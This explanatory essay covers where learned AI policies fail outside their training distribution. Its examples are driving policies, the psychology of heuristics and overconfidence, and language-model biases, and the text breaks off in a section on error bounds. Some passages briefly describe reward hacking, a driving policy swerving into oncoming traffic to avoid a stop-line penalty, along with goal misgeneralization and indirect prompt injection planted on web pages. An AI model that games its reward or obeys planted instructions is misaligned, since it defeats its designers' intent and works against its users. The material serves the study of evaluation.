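# Where learned AI policies fail outside their training distribution, and how evaluations look for those failures

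## Policies, training distributions and three kinds of unfamiliar situation

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. A self-driving car's policy takes in the positions of nearby vehicles and the shape of the road, and outputs a steering angle and an acceleration. A Go program's policy takes in a board position and outputs a move. The policy of a language-model agent (a language model that can browse, run code or send messages) takes in the text so far and outputs the next piece of text, which may be a command. Programmers can write a policy by hand, but a training procedure fits a learned policy to data or through practice, and nobody has written down what it will do in most situations.

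Learned policies tend to work well in situations like those they were trained on and to fail in some others. Testers can target these failures if they cluster in situations that can be described in advance, but if the failures are scattered, testers can do little except run the system for a very long time and count them.

### How training produces a driving policy

Driving is a convenient example because researchers train driving policies in all the main ways. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compares imitation, reinforcement learning and a mixture of the two. Its simulated scenes start from nine-second recordings that the robotaxi company Waymo made on real roads. The simulated car observes its own state, the nearest road users within 50 metres and up to 128 nearby pieces of road.

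Imitation learning trains a policy π to copy the human drivers in such recordings. The data are pairs of an observation o and the action a that the human took. Training minimizes the sum of −log π(a | o) over all the pairs, which makes the human actions as probable as possible under the policy. The sum has no term for crashes, so the policy avoids them only to the extent that the humans did. The data also contain little about what to do after a small error by the policy has put the car where no human driver would have been.

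In reinforcement learning, a policy learns without a teacher. It acts in a simulator, a reward function scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Here the reward is +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Training uses self-play, meaning that every other car in the scene runs the same policy, so the other cars drive better as the policy improves. Cornelisse and colleagues trained the policy for 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving.

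With such a simple reward, a car that reaches its destination in reverse or on the wrong side of the road scores as well as any other. One remedy is to add reward terms. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), who hope to deploy their policy on the streets of Tartu, Estonia, use eight terms in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, including penalties for crossing a red light and for harsh acceleration. Cornelisse and colleagues instead train a small imitation policy on 30 minutes of human driving, then penalise the self-play policy for straying from it. This cut the policy's at-fault collisions in replayed human traffic from 2.1% of scenarios to 0.7%.

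Language-model training uses the same methods in sequence. A model first learns to imitate the writers of a huge body of text by predicting the next token (a word or part of one). It then imitates examples of the desired behaviour, and after that it is trained by reinforcement learning on ratings or on answers that a program can check. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) applies this sequence to a driving policy. The policy starts as a model already trained on images and text, and learns from written explanations of driving decisions to produce its reasoning and then a path for roughly the next six seconds. Finally, it gets rewards for sound reasoning and for a path that matches it. NVIDIA took this approach because driving systems trained by imitation remain brittle in rare and dangerous situations, where examples are sparse.

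### Shifted, rare and contrived situations

The training distribution is the set of situations a policy met in training and how often it met each one. The deployment distribution describes the situations it meets in use in the same way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls these p₀ and p*, and warns that where they differ, a system may perform badly while wrongly assuming that it performs well. Its example is a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which makes many errors on noisy ones, often with high confidence. A tester therefore can't rely on the system to flag unfamiliar situations.

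A shifted situation is one that is common in use but poorly covered by training. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy by self-play and tested it at intervals on 1,000 busy scenes. The policy caused almost no collisions when the other cars were copies of itself. Its collision rate was about ten times as high when the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard set of rules for keeping to a lane and holding a safe gap, and the rate did not improve steadily over 100 billion training steps. Keeping to a lane and holding a safe gap is ordinary driving, but the policy had never encountered cars that followed those rules during training.

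The gap is smaller in human traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues' pure self-play policy collided in 1.0% of scenarios when driving among copies of itself and in 2.7% when driving among replayed human drivers. Part of that difference comes from the method, since a replayed car follows its recorded path whatever happens and can run into the back of the car under test. Counting only the collisions that the policy caused lowers the second figure to 2.1%.

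Some unfamiliar situations arise by chance and are rare in both training and use. The driving literature calls them the long tail. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how rare they are in Waymo's logs. They wrote search criteria for categories such as construction zones, vehicles cutting in, and animals or furniture on the road, then applied them to 6,391,012 miles of driving. The search selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of all the driving.

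The label "long tail" tends to obscure whether a situation is rare in the world or only rare in a dataset. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) counts night driving as long-tail because daytime recordings make up 88% of the scenarios, even though night driving is common. A policy trained mostly on daytime recordings is in a shifted situation when it drives at night, and its developers can fix that by collecting more night recordings, which are not hard to get.

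Contrived situations rarely or never arise unless an opponent or a tester arranges them. One example is a traffic cone placed on the bonnet of a robotaxi. Another is a web page with hidden instructions for any language model that reads it to do something its user never asked for, a technique called indirect prompt injection.

Contrived situations can later arise in ordinary use. In 2016 Adam Millard-Ball, then at UC Santa Cruz, modelled the crosswalk as a game of chicken. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a human driver runs some risk that the driver is distracted or reckless. A self-driving car is cautious by design, so the risk mostly disappears and stepping out becomes worthwhile. UC Santa Cruz summarised the prediction as pedestrians acting with impunity, and The Register (2016) noted that the passenger's ride could become exceedingly slow.

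Eight years later, The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo bullying is suddenly a trend. Can the company stop it?* (2024) described people cutting robotaxis off at stop signs, standing in front of them, and putting cones on them to stop them from moving. Some did it for a laugh, and one group blocked a car to get the phone number of the woman inside. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes a man who punched at a car's windows and kept its three passengers stuck for six minutes, until he stepped far enough away for the car to drive off. Press reports can't establish how often this happens, so they can't contradict Waymo's statement to the Standard that such events were "exceedingly rare" among hundreds of thousands of monthly trips. They do show that some people deliberately create these situations outside any test because they get something out of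 it.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses that confirmed 15,300 instances of planted instructions on 11,700 pages, about one page in 100,000. Most came from a small number of recurring templates, which suggests that copying an attack takes little effort. An agent that opened a hundred random pages per task would encounter a page with planted instructions about once every thousand tasks. Real agents do not browse at random, and attackers who stand to profit will put the text where agents go, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. Planted instructions are still rare by page count, but agents can now encounter them without a researcher setting up the situation.

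### What share of the failures falls in one region

Saying that failures cluster needs a number behind it. Divide everything a policy can meet in use into regions that do not overlap. Let P(A) be the probability that an episode falls in region A, and f(A) the probability that the policy fails in an episode of that kind. Then

share of all failures that fall in A = P(A) f(A) / Σ P(B) f(B),

where the sum runs over every region B, including A itself.

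The denominator is the overall failure rate. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) estimate the reliability of image classifiers with the same sum. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate the error rate in each, and weight it by the probability that an input in use falls in that cell. Software engineers call the distribution of these probabilities the operational profile.

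Suppose a policy runs for a million episodes, 0.1% of which fall in a region where it fails 20% of the time, and it fails in 0.01% of the rest. It then fails 200 times in the region's 1,000 episodes and about 100 times in the other 999,000. Two thirds of the failures occur in a thousandth of the episodes, so a tester who knows the region can find most of the failures with very little testing.

If the policy were ten times worse in ordinary episodes, with a failure rate of 0.1%, the region would still produce its 200 failures, but the rest would produce about 1,000, and the region's share would drop to a sixth. A region met in one episode in a thousand holds most of the failures only if the policy fails there more than 999 times as often as elsewhere. A high failure rate in a rare region therefore does not by itself show that failures concentrate there, because the region's share depends just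 as much on how often the policy fails elsewhere.

The same arithmetic applies to contrived situations. If the policy always fails in such a situation but nobody ever arranges it, P(A) is zero and the region contributes no failures. If people start arranging it in one episode in 10,000, it adds 100 failures per million episodes, as many as all the ordinary episodes in the first example combined, even though the policy hasn't changed.

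P(A) is hard to obtain in practice. Zhao and colleagues have to assume that their dataset reflects actual use, but concede that it may not, because developers usually collect training data in balanced proportions. Benchmarks of difficult scenes are no better as a source. *nuReasoning* (2026), a collection of long-tail driving clips, comes with a warning that its proportions describe a curated set, not how often events naturally occur.

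### Why the description has to come first

If we define A after seeing the failures, as the set of episodes in which they happened, the formula gives 100%. Every failure then falls in A and the failure rate in A is 1, but we learn nothing because both results follow from how we defined A.

People often call a failure an "edge case" only after it has happened. On a Californian freeway, a driverless Waymo came up behind police cars that were holding back traffic while someone cleared debris, and tried to pass them. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, calls this kind of traffic break a routine manoeuvre, and quotes a Reddit user who calls such episodes "interesting corner cases". The user may be right, but the label came after the video and would have fitted almost anything the car got wrong. It could just as easily be applied afterwards to the construction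 zones, flooded roads, chains and gates that the Los Angeles Times' *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026) lists among the reasons for Waymo's recalls.

A failure region is therefore identifiable only if someone can describe it before seeing the failures in it, using features that a tester could check without running the policy. Most of the eleven categories in Xu and colleagues meet this standard. For example, anyone could apply the description "vehicles cutting in" to new logs. The two exceptions are a category of scenes that staff picked by hand as challenging and a category for scenes that fit nowhere else.

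A useful region is described in advance, is small, and has a high failure rate. "All driving" can be described in advance and contains every failure, but it is too wide. Xu and colleagues have a category for special vehicles, which might well have included the police cars on the freeway, but it would also include a great many uneventful encounters, each of which raises P(A) and lowers f(A).

### Incompetence and the wrong goal

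*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of failure outside the training distribution: capability misgeneralization, in which a policy acts incompetently, and goal misgeneralization, in which it competently advances a goal its designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) illustrates the second with an agent that still avoids every obstacle but navigates to the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds that a failure is of this second kind only if the system is capable of the intended goal in the new situation but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal; otherwise, the failure is one of capability.

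One failure of the Tartu policy was probably plain incompetence. On the roads of another simulator, CARLA, the policy sometimes stopped midway through a tight turn that it had room to finish. Sisask and colleagues suspect that the training map had no such turns, but they did not test this.

In training, the simulator penalised a car for touching the stop line at a red light, but the line spanned only the lane entering the junction. The policy learned to avoid the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and driving round the end of the line. Sisask and colleagues examined 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16% to this manoeuvre. Most of the others occurred because CARLA, unlike the training simulator, also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red. The manoeuvre takes skill, and it isn't a response to an unfamiliar situation,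 because it avoided the penalty in training too. This is usually called reward hacking, and it can happen at any ordinary traffic light.

Testers need to search for the two kinds of failure in different ways. Incompetence is most likely in situations that training covered thinly, and a tester who knows the training data has some idea which those are. A wrong goal shows in situations where it and the intended goal lead to different actions. These situations may be quite common, and better skills can make the outcome worse. The two kinds of failure are also hard to tell apart by observing the system. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that in real settings a wrong goal often produces what looks like a loss of capability, and that nobody can yet show conclusively that a given system has learned a wrong goal.

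The question is whether someone who knows how a policy came about can describe, in advance, a small region that contains a large share of its failures in use, and whether the situations in that region are shifted, rare or contrived. The evidence includes a psychological theory of simple decision rules, mathematical results on learning, controlled experiments, trained opponents, simulator searches, staged scenarios, statistical estimates of rare failures, and the records of robotaxis on public roads. These methods measure different parts of the formula. A trained opponent can show that f(A) is high but leaves P(A) unknown, whereas a crash record reflects the product of the two and can rarely be used to estimate either one separately.

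## Ecological rationality: where simple rules work and where they should fail

Psychologists were studying where decision rules fail long before anyone trained a driving policy. One result is the theory of ecological rationality, which holds that a rule is good or bad only relative to the environment where someone uses it. The theory deals mainly with heuristics, which are decision rules that ignore part of the available information. Its explanation of why heuristics often do well also implies where they should do badly.

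The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon started this line of work in the 1950s. Economic theory assumed an agent who knows every option, foresees every consequence and works out which option is best. Simon wanted a theory for organisms that have to act with limited knowledge and computing power. Gigerenzer (2024) recounts in *The rationality wars* that Simon later compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors, because neither explains behaviour by itself.

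Egon Brunswik, who studied perception, thought of an organism as inferring something distant, such as the quality of a mate, from cues close at hand, such as the light that reaches its eye. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted experimenters to choose situations as carefully as they choose people. Testing a representative group of students on an unrepresentative set of puzzles doesn't show how well they cope with the problems in their own lives.

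In the 1990s Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their colleagues combined the two ideas in a research programme. They wrote heuristics down as exact procedures, tested them on data, and looked for the environments in which each one works. They were arguing against the heuristics-and-biases programme of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which compared people's judgments with logic and probability theory and attributed the differences to heuristics.

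### Take-the-best, step by step

The programme's standard example is a heuristic called take-the-best. It answers questions of the form "which of these two scores higher?". Suppose someone has to say which of two German cities has more inhabitants, and knows four yes/no facts about each: whether it is a state capital, has a football team in the top division, has a university, and hosts a trade fair. Each fact is a cue. A cue discriminates between two cities if one has it and the other doesn't, and its validity is

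v = C / (C + W),

where C counts the pairs in which the cue discriminates and points to the larger city, and W the pairs in which it discriminates and points to the smaller one. If the city with the football team is the larger one in 80 of the 100 pairs where only one city has a team, the cue's validity is 0.8.

The rule has three steps:

1. Look up the cues in order of validity, highest first.
2. Stop at the first cue that discriminates.
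3. Choose the option that has that cue. If no cue discriminates, guess.

Suppose the cue order is capital, football team, university, trade fair. Cities A and B are both capitals, and neither has a football team. Only A has a university, and only B has a trade fair. The first two cues don't discriminate between the cities, but the university cue does, so the rule picks A and stops before reaching the trade fair cue.

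An obvious alternative to take-the-best is to give each cue a weight and add up the weights of the cues each city has. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the two methods always agree, because each weight is larger than the sum of all the later ones (8 > 4 + 2 + 1, 4 > 2 + 1, 2 > 1), so later cues can't outweigh the cue that decided the choice. Weights like these are called noncompensatory.

With weights 5, 4, 3 and 2, the later cues can outweigh it. Four yes/no cues allow 16 different profiles, and so 120 pairs of different profiles. Take-the-best picks the option with the higher sum in 110 of them, picks the one with the lower sum in seven, and makes a choice in three where the sums are equal. The ten exceptions look like this:

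| Cues that only the chosen option has | Cues that only the other option has | Number of pairs | Chosen option's sum minus the other's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 1 | −4 |
| 1 | 2, 3 | 2 | −2 |
| 1 | 2, 4 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 2 | −1 |
| 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3, 4 | 2 | 0 |

In all seven wrong choices, at least two later cues contradict the deciding one.

A tester can identify these ten pairs without knowing the weights, as long as the weights decrease down the list. The tester goes down the cues and keeps a running count of each option's yeses. If one option's count never falls behind the other's and is ahead at least once, that option cumulatively dominates, and take-the-best agrees with any weighted sum whose weights decrease in this way. Of the 120 pairs, only these ten have no cumulatively dominant option. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *Ecological rationality and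 economics*, list cumulative dominance as one of three conditions that are each sufficient for agreement. The others are noncompensatory weights and plain dominance, where one option is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one.

This is a small example of an identifiable failure region. If all 120 pairs are equally common, the region contains a twelfth of the cases, and the rule fails in 70% of those and nowhere else. A tester can describe the region before anyone runs the rule, because the description uses only the cue values and their order.

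In 2013, Özgür Şimşek checked how often these conditions hold in 51 real data sets from fields such as biology, business and medicine. In the median data set, at least one of the three conditions held in about 90% of comparisons. That is a little less striking than it sounds, since the four-cue example reaches 92% when every profile is equally common. With ten cues, though, cumulative dominance would hold in only about two thirds of pairs drawn this way, and Şimşek's data sets had between 3 and 21 cues. Real cues probably agree with one another more often than they would by chance, which makes the conditions more likely to hold. The 90% also measures agreement with a weighted sum, which can itself be wrong.

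### Why ignoring information can improve prediction

A rule that agrees with a weighted sum saves effort. To predict better than the sum, it needs some other advantage, and the usual explanation is a result from statistics. When someone estimates a quantity from a sample, the expected squared error splits into parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the difference between the true value and the average estimate over all the samples one might have drawn. Variance is how much the estimates vary from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the error that no method can remove.

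Suppose a planner wants to know the average number of passengers on a new bus line, and daily counts vary with a standard deviation of 10. The average of n days has no bias and a variance of 100/n. A fixed guess that is off by 2 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, because it ignores the data. The guess has the lower expected squared error until there are 25 days of counts. Beyond 25 days, the average is always the better estimate.

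Take-the-best is somewhere between the guess and the average. It uses data to order the cues but doesn't estimate weights, and it ignores relationships between the cues. It is therefore less likely to fit patterns that appear in the sample only by chance. In environments where it nearly always agrees with the weighted sum, it adds little bias, so its lower variance can make it the better predictor.

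Simple rules sometimes match or beat more complex models. Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim found in 2008 that managers who drop any customer who has bought nothing for nine months predict future purchases better than a standard statistical model that uses more of the purchase record. Gigerenzer also describes data sets on which take-the-best and similar rules did as well as or better than modern machine-learning methods. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nick Chater and colleagues found in 2003 that standard learning algorithms did just as well as take-the-best. Nobody has found a simple rule that does well on every data set, and the theory gives no reason to expect one.

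Bias and variance add up to the total error only when error is measured as squared error. Take-the-best makes choices that are either right or wrong, and for such errors bias and variance combine multiplicatively. The sum still roughly explains why less information can help, but we can't use it to calculate how much it helps in a given case.

The argument also assumes that new cases come from the same environment as the old ones, which is the important assumption for understanding where policies fail. A fixed guess that is off by 2 stays off by 2 only while the bus line stays the same. If a school opens next to it, the guess may be off by 40, and ignoring the data will no longer be a good strategy.

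### What this predicts about failures

A rule that relies on a cue will make mistakes where the cue does not predict the outcome. This is nearly a truism unless we can describe those places without referring to the rule's mistakes. For example, state capitals tend to be big cities in Germany, but many are small in the United States. Someone who learned in Germany to judge a city's size by whether it is a state capital would make many mistakes about American cities, and anyone with an atlas could have predicted this.

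The theory also predicts that a tester will find few errors by drawing cases at random from the environment the rule is fitted to, and many by picking tricky cases. Random draws should turn up few because fitting the rule to that environment means getting its common cases right. The ten exceptional pairs in the table are the obvious tricky cases, because only in those can take-the-best and the weighted sum disagree. A test of only those pairs would show a failure rate of 70%, while a random draw from all 120 pairs would show 6%.

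A simple rule can still make many errors on a random sample if the environment has changed. For example, a random sample of American cities would quickly show that the capital cue is unreliable there. The theory therefore predicts failures both in contrived situations and in environments that have changed.

*Made to Measure* (Bullock and Todd, 1999) gives an example of how a careless choice of cases can distort an evaluation. Students with two job offers ask a professor which university to choose. One professor is right about roughly 80% of all possible pairs of universities, and a colleague is right about roughly 70%. The students may still do better with the colleague. If the pairs that the first professor gets wrong make up 50% of the choices students actually face, and the pairs that the colleague gets wrong make up 5%, then the first professor gives good advice half the time and the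 colleague 95% of the time. An exam that covered every pair once would rank the two professors in the wrong order.

Bullock and Todd add that some mistakes are more serious than others. The formula for failure shares counts every failure equally, so a scraped mirror counts the same as an injured pedestrian. Multiplying each region's term by the average severity of failures there corrects this, and can change which region matters most.

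Brunswik's remedy is representative sampling, which means drawing test cases with the frequencies they have in the environment of interest. This gives an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate, which no collection of hard cases can give, but it is poor at finding regions the policy rarely enters. If a policy performs badly in a region it enters once in a thousand episodes, a random test of 300 episodes will miss that region about 74% of the time. Representative sampling also works only if someone has decided which environment is of interest and can sample from it.

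Supporters of the ecological programme have long objected to psychologists who judge rationality by unusual tasks. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos warn against relying on tasks on which rival theories disagree sharply, since such tasks may hardly ever occur outside the laboratory. They compare the results with optical illusions, which are real but seldom cause trouble in everyday life. The objection is fair when the aim is to estimate how often people err outside the laboratory. But testers can learn how a rule works from hard cases, as Bullock and Todd grant, and then look for situations outside the laboratory where the same thing will happen.

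### Overconfidence and the choice of questions

The best-known test of the sampling prediction is about confidence. In the 1970s and 1980s, psychologists asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and had them state how sure they were. People were overconfident. When they said they were 80% sure, for example, they were right noticeably less than 80% of the time.

Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting suspected that the choice of questions was producing the apparent overconfidence. Someone who uses the football cue and knows that it is right 80% of the time would sensibly say "80% sure" about a pair where the cue discriminates. If a tester has 100 such pairs and wants an interesting quiz, the tester might keep all 20 in which the cue misleads but only 30 of the 80 in which it works. The person would still say 80% but get 30 out of 50 right, which is 60%.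 The 20 points of "overconfidence" would come entirely from the tester's selection.

Participants in their 1991 experiments answered a set of selected general-knowledge questions and a set about pairs of West German cities, with the cities drawn at random from all those above a certain size. Confidence exceeded accuracy by about 14 percentage points on the general-knowledge questions, but the gap was close to zero on the city questions.

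The selected questions were also much harder. People tend to look overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones, regardless of who chose the questions. Dale Griffin and Tversky made this argument in 1992, using randomly drawn pairs of American states. They asked people which state had the larger population, the higher voter turnout, or the higher rate of high-school graduation. On turnout and graduation, people did about as well as chance, yet their confidence stayed clearly above 50%. The random draw rules out a tester picking misleading pairs. Griffin and Tversky's explanation was that people respond to how striking the evidence is and give too little thought to how reliable it is. Kahneman and Tversky relied on findings like this one in their 1996 reply to Gigerenzer, where they maintained that overconfidence was real.

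In 2000, Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson reviewed 130 data sets from studies using two-choice general-knowledge questions. Average overconfidence was about nine percentage points where researchers had selected the questions and about one point where they had sampled them representatively. Differences in difficulty did not explain this gap. After the reviewers corrected for some statistical artefacts (for example, a person who gets every question right can't be overconfident), most of the link between difficulty and overconfidence disappeared.

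The review is good evidence that selection produced most of the overconfidence in this kind of quiz. It doesn't rule out Griffin and Tversky's finding about states, because people can be badly wrong on some topics even if overconfidence averages one point. A defender of the ecological view can answer that hardly anyone gets feedback on graduation rates, so people have never had the chance to learn which cues work. That seems right, but it narrows the theory to predicting few errors under random sampling only where people have had enough experience of the environment to adapt to it.

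Juslin later studied what happens when people have too little experience. In a 2007 model described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people recall a few cases and assume that these represent the whole. Even if the cases are a fair sample, a handful of remembered city sizes will usually span a narrower range than city sizes in general, so the person gives a range that is too narrow and feels too sure of it. This is the variance problem again, because the error comes from too little data rather than from unfairly chosen questions or a changed environment.

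Gigerenzer also reports that overconfidence disappears when people say how many of their last ten answers were right instead of how sure they are of each. This result is easy to confuse with the sampling one, but here the questions are chosen the same way and only the judgment people are asked to make changes. Someone can know that they usually get three in ten wrong and still be sure of each answer as they give it.

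Sampling also mattered in an experiment on base rates, the overall frequencies that people are supposed to take into account. Kahneman and Tversky told participants that a description of a man had been picked at random from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, but the researchers had made it up to suggest an engineer. Participants paid little attention to the proportions in the pool. When Gigerenzer, Wolfgang Hell and Hartmut Blank let people draw the descriptions from an urn themselves in 1988, this neglect largely disappeared. People may have been right to doubt the original story, though the experiment can't show that they doubted it because the description was made up.

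### When the environment changes

Animals provide a test of simple rules that no researcher designed. In an evolutionary trap, a cue that used to lead an animal to a good choice leads it to a bad one after its surroundings change rapidly. Martin Schlaepfer, Michael Runge and Paul Sherman set out the idea in 2002.

Sea turtles hatch on beaches at night and crawl towards the brighter, lower horizon. For most of their history that was the sea, which reflects the moon and stars. On a beach with hotels behind it, the brighter horizon is often inland, so the hatchlings crawl towards the road. They are still following the same rule competently, but it fails because the brighter horizon is no longer over the water.

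Mayflies find water by looking for horizontally polarised light, which a water surface reflects. In 1998 György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics explained that mayflies were laying their eggs on dry roads because asphalt can polarise light more strongly than water does. The insects therefore prefer the road to the stream beside it. The rule "go where the cue is strongest" works until something that wasn't in the original environment produces a stronger cue than the real target.

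The mayfly case also shows that knowing the cue can be enough to find the next trap. A list of insects found dead on roads would not have given anyone a reason to test solar panels, but their smooth dark surfaces polarise light in the same way. Horváth and colleagues went on to test them and found that the panels attracted mayflies and that white lines across the panels reduced the attraction.

These are shifted situations. No one put up the hotel lights to fool turtles, and every hatchling on a lit beach encounters them, so a random sample of nights there would show the failure at once. We can't tell from these examples how often a changed environment produces a trap, because biologists write up the traps they find and don't usually publish papers about animals whose cues still work after a road is built.

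Trained systems can be caught in the same way if they learn to rely on a single strong cue, which neural networks often do.

### Which environment?

A serious criticism of ecological rationality is that it judges rules relative to an environment, so a theorist who chooses the environment after seeing the behaviour can make almost any behaviour look sensible.

Suppose an animal has two feeding sites, one with food on 70% of visits and the other on 30%. Always going to the better site yields food 70% of the time. Many animals instead split their visits 70 to 30, which yields food 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. According to Bullock and Todd, psychologists who found people doing something similar called it irrational, while biologists looked for circumstances in which it is beneficial. Such circumstances are easy to find. For example, if competitors crowd the better site, some visits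 to the other one make sense. But finding such a circumstance tells us very little if the search can continue until it succeeds.

Bullock and Todd concede that the approach is circular. The environment that shaped an evolved mechanism is usually in the past and poorly known, so researchers infer it from present behaviour and then use it to explain present behaviour. Bullock and Todd argue that this circularity is harmless because each round produces new, testable predictions. That is a good answer when someone tests the predictions, as happened with the solar panels, but not when the proposed environment explains only the behaviour that suggested it.

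It is easier to identify the environment a learned policy was adapted to than the ancestral environment that shaped human heuristics. Developers have the recordings, the simulator and the reward, and can consult them before looking at any failures. For driving policies trained on Waymo recordings, a tester can count how often each situation appears in the training data. Language models are harder because the text is vast and the later stages of training reward something different from predicting text, but testers can still consult the training record instead of guessing.

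### How hard it is to fit rules to an environment

So far we have assumed that evolution, learning or training fits the rules to the environment. Gigerenzer describes the mind as an "adaptive toolbox", a collection of heuristics plus some way of choosing the right one for the occasion. Although each heuristic is easy to use, finding a good collection may be hard.

*Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this worry. Its model environment consists of events, situations (each a particular combination of events), possible actions, and a list of which actions are satisfactory in which situations. A heuristic is a short chain of checks: if this event is present, take that action, otherwise go to the next check, with a default action at the end. A toolbox is a set of these chains plus another chain that selects among them. Its ecological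 rationality is the share of situations in which it picks a satisfactory action. A situation can appear in the list several times, so the measure can reflect how common it is.

The number of possible toolboxes grows very quickly with the number of actions and events. With ten actions and 40 events, there are about 6 × 10⁸⁶, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. Some huge spaces can be searched efficiently, but Rich and colleagues prove that finding an adequate toolbox is NP-hard. No known method is guaranteed to solve NP-hard problems in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

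Part of the proof shows that a fast method for finding toolboxes would also solve a known hard problem about networks, which is to choose a few points such that every other point is next to at least one of them. The two problems are similar because a small toolbox must rely on a few cues that together handle all the situations, and choosing those cues is the hard part.

The difficulty remains even if every environment is guaranteed to have a good toolbox. It also remains if there are only two actions to choose from, and if the environment changes by one event, situation or action at a time, starting from a toolbox that already works. Requiring the toolbox to work in only some fixed share of situations, for any share above zero, doesn't help either. Consistent with this, the earlier paper *How did Homo Heuristicus become ecologically rational?* (Otworowska, Sweers and colleagues, 2015) simulated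 the evolution of toolboxes and reported, as a preliminary result, that the survivors were good enough to survive but not ecologically rational.

Rich and colleagues call the toolbox theory incomplete rather than false, because it doesn't explain how good toolboxes come about. The theorem is about guarantees across all the environments that fit the model, and real environments may have structure that makes the search easier. Training even a very small neural network is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet people routinely train large ones with good results and no guarantee.

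The result still weakens one prediction, that a rule will fail only where the environment has changed, where doing better would have taken too many resources, or where a tester has searched for failures. That prediction assumes perfect adaptation. If adaptation is a search that can stop at "good enough", some failures will remain in familiar, common situations, and a tester who looks only at unfamiliar ones will miss them. The Tartu driving policy, for example, swung into the oncoming lane at red lights in its own training simulator.

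### Which biases of language models are real?

The dispute over human rationality has started again, this time over language models. Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave models the kind of problems psychologists use to show biases in people, and reported that the models have such biases too. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, did this on a larger scale, with 30,000 tests covering 30 biases in 20 models. Both studies use problems researchers wrote for testing, so they can't show how often a bias affects the answers people get in ordinary use.

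In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, asks which of the alleged biases are really biases. He argues on ecological grounds that the behaviour can be defended in three cases. In the first, a model's knowledge of a subject affects its reasoning about "if … then" statements. In the second, a model that extracts drug interactions from text appears to favour information that is easy to recall. In the third, a model that writes code sticks too closely to code it has been shown.

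A code model's reliance on what is already in a programmer's file can be defended in this way. That code is usually relevant to what comes next, so a model that relies on it will usually do better than one that ignores it. The same habit looks like a bias when a tester puts misleading code in the file. As with the football cue and the unfair quiz, it would be a mistake to report the score on such a test as the model's error rate. The habit is still a concern in ordinary use, because programmers do leave wrong code in their files, and one would have to count how often they do.

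Thorstad makes an exception in his defence for framing effects, in which a model's answer depends on how a choice is worded. He accepts Talboy and Fuller's evidence that language models show these effects, and he considers them undesirable. The classic example in humans concerns a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves no one. Tversky and Kahneman found that 72% of people chose the certain programme when the choice was worded this way, but 78% chose the gamble when the same programmes were described by how many would die.

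He departs here from Gigerenzer, who regards people's attention to framing as intelligent. A speaker who says "200 will be saved" rather than "400 will die" may be hinting at a recommendation, and a good listener picks it up. A language model could well have learned the same habit from human text. But the person who types the question into a chatbot has often just copied the wording from somewhere and isn't hinting at anything. Someone who wants advice about 600 lives presumably doesn't want it to depend on which version they copied.

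Framing effects are also much easier to test for than most of the failures in this debate. The tester only has to ask the question both ways and see whether the answer changes, without knowing the right answer or settling which environment the model is adapted to. The philosopher Adam Bales has examined the further question of whether an opponent could exploit such inconsistencies in AI systems for gain. In people, the evidence for such losses is thin. Gigerenzer and two colleagues reviewed more than a hundred studies of people with circular preferences, who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and found no evidence that a trader had used those preferences to drain anyone of money. But few traders have tried, and a chatbot that answers strangers all day would give them many more chances.

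## Mathematical results on situations that training rarely visits

Training minimises a learned policy's average loss, so a failure that occurs only rarely barely affects that average and may persist through a great deal of training. For example, developers can train a chatbot not to contradict itself if it does so in one conversation out of ten, but the habit may remain if it appears in only one out of a hundred thousand. A line of algebra shows how badly a policy can do in a rare situation while its average still looks excellent.

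### What a low average error allows

Let e be a policy's average failure rate. This is the sum of P(B) f(B) over all regions B, the denominator in the formula for failure shares. No term can exceed the total, so for any region A

f(A) ≤ e / P(A).

Suppose a policy's average failure rate, e, is 0.001, or one failure in a thousand episodes. In a region that makes up a tenth of all episodes, the policy can fail at most 1% of the time. In a region that makes up a hundredth, the limit is 10%. In a region that makes up a thousandth or less, the policy could fail every time.

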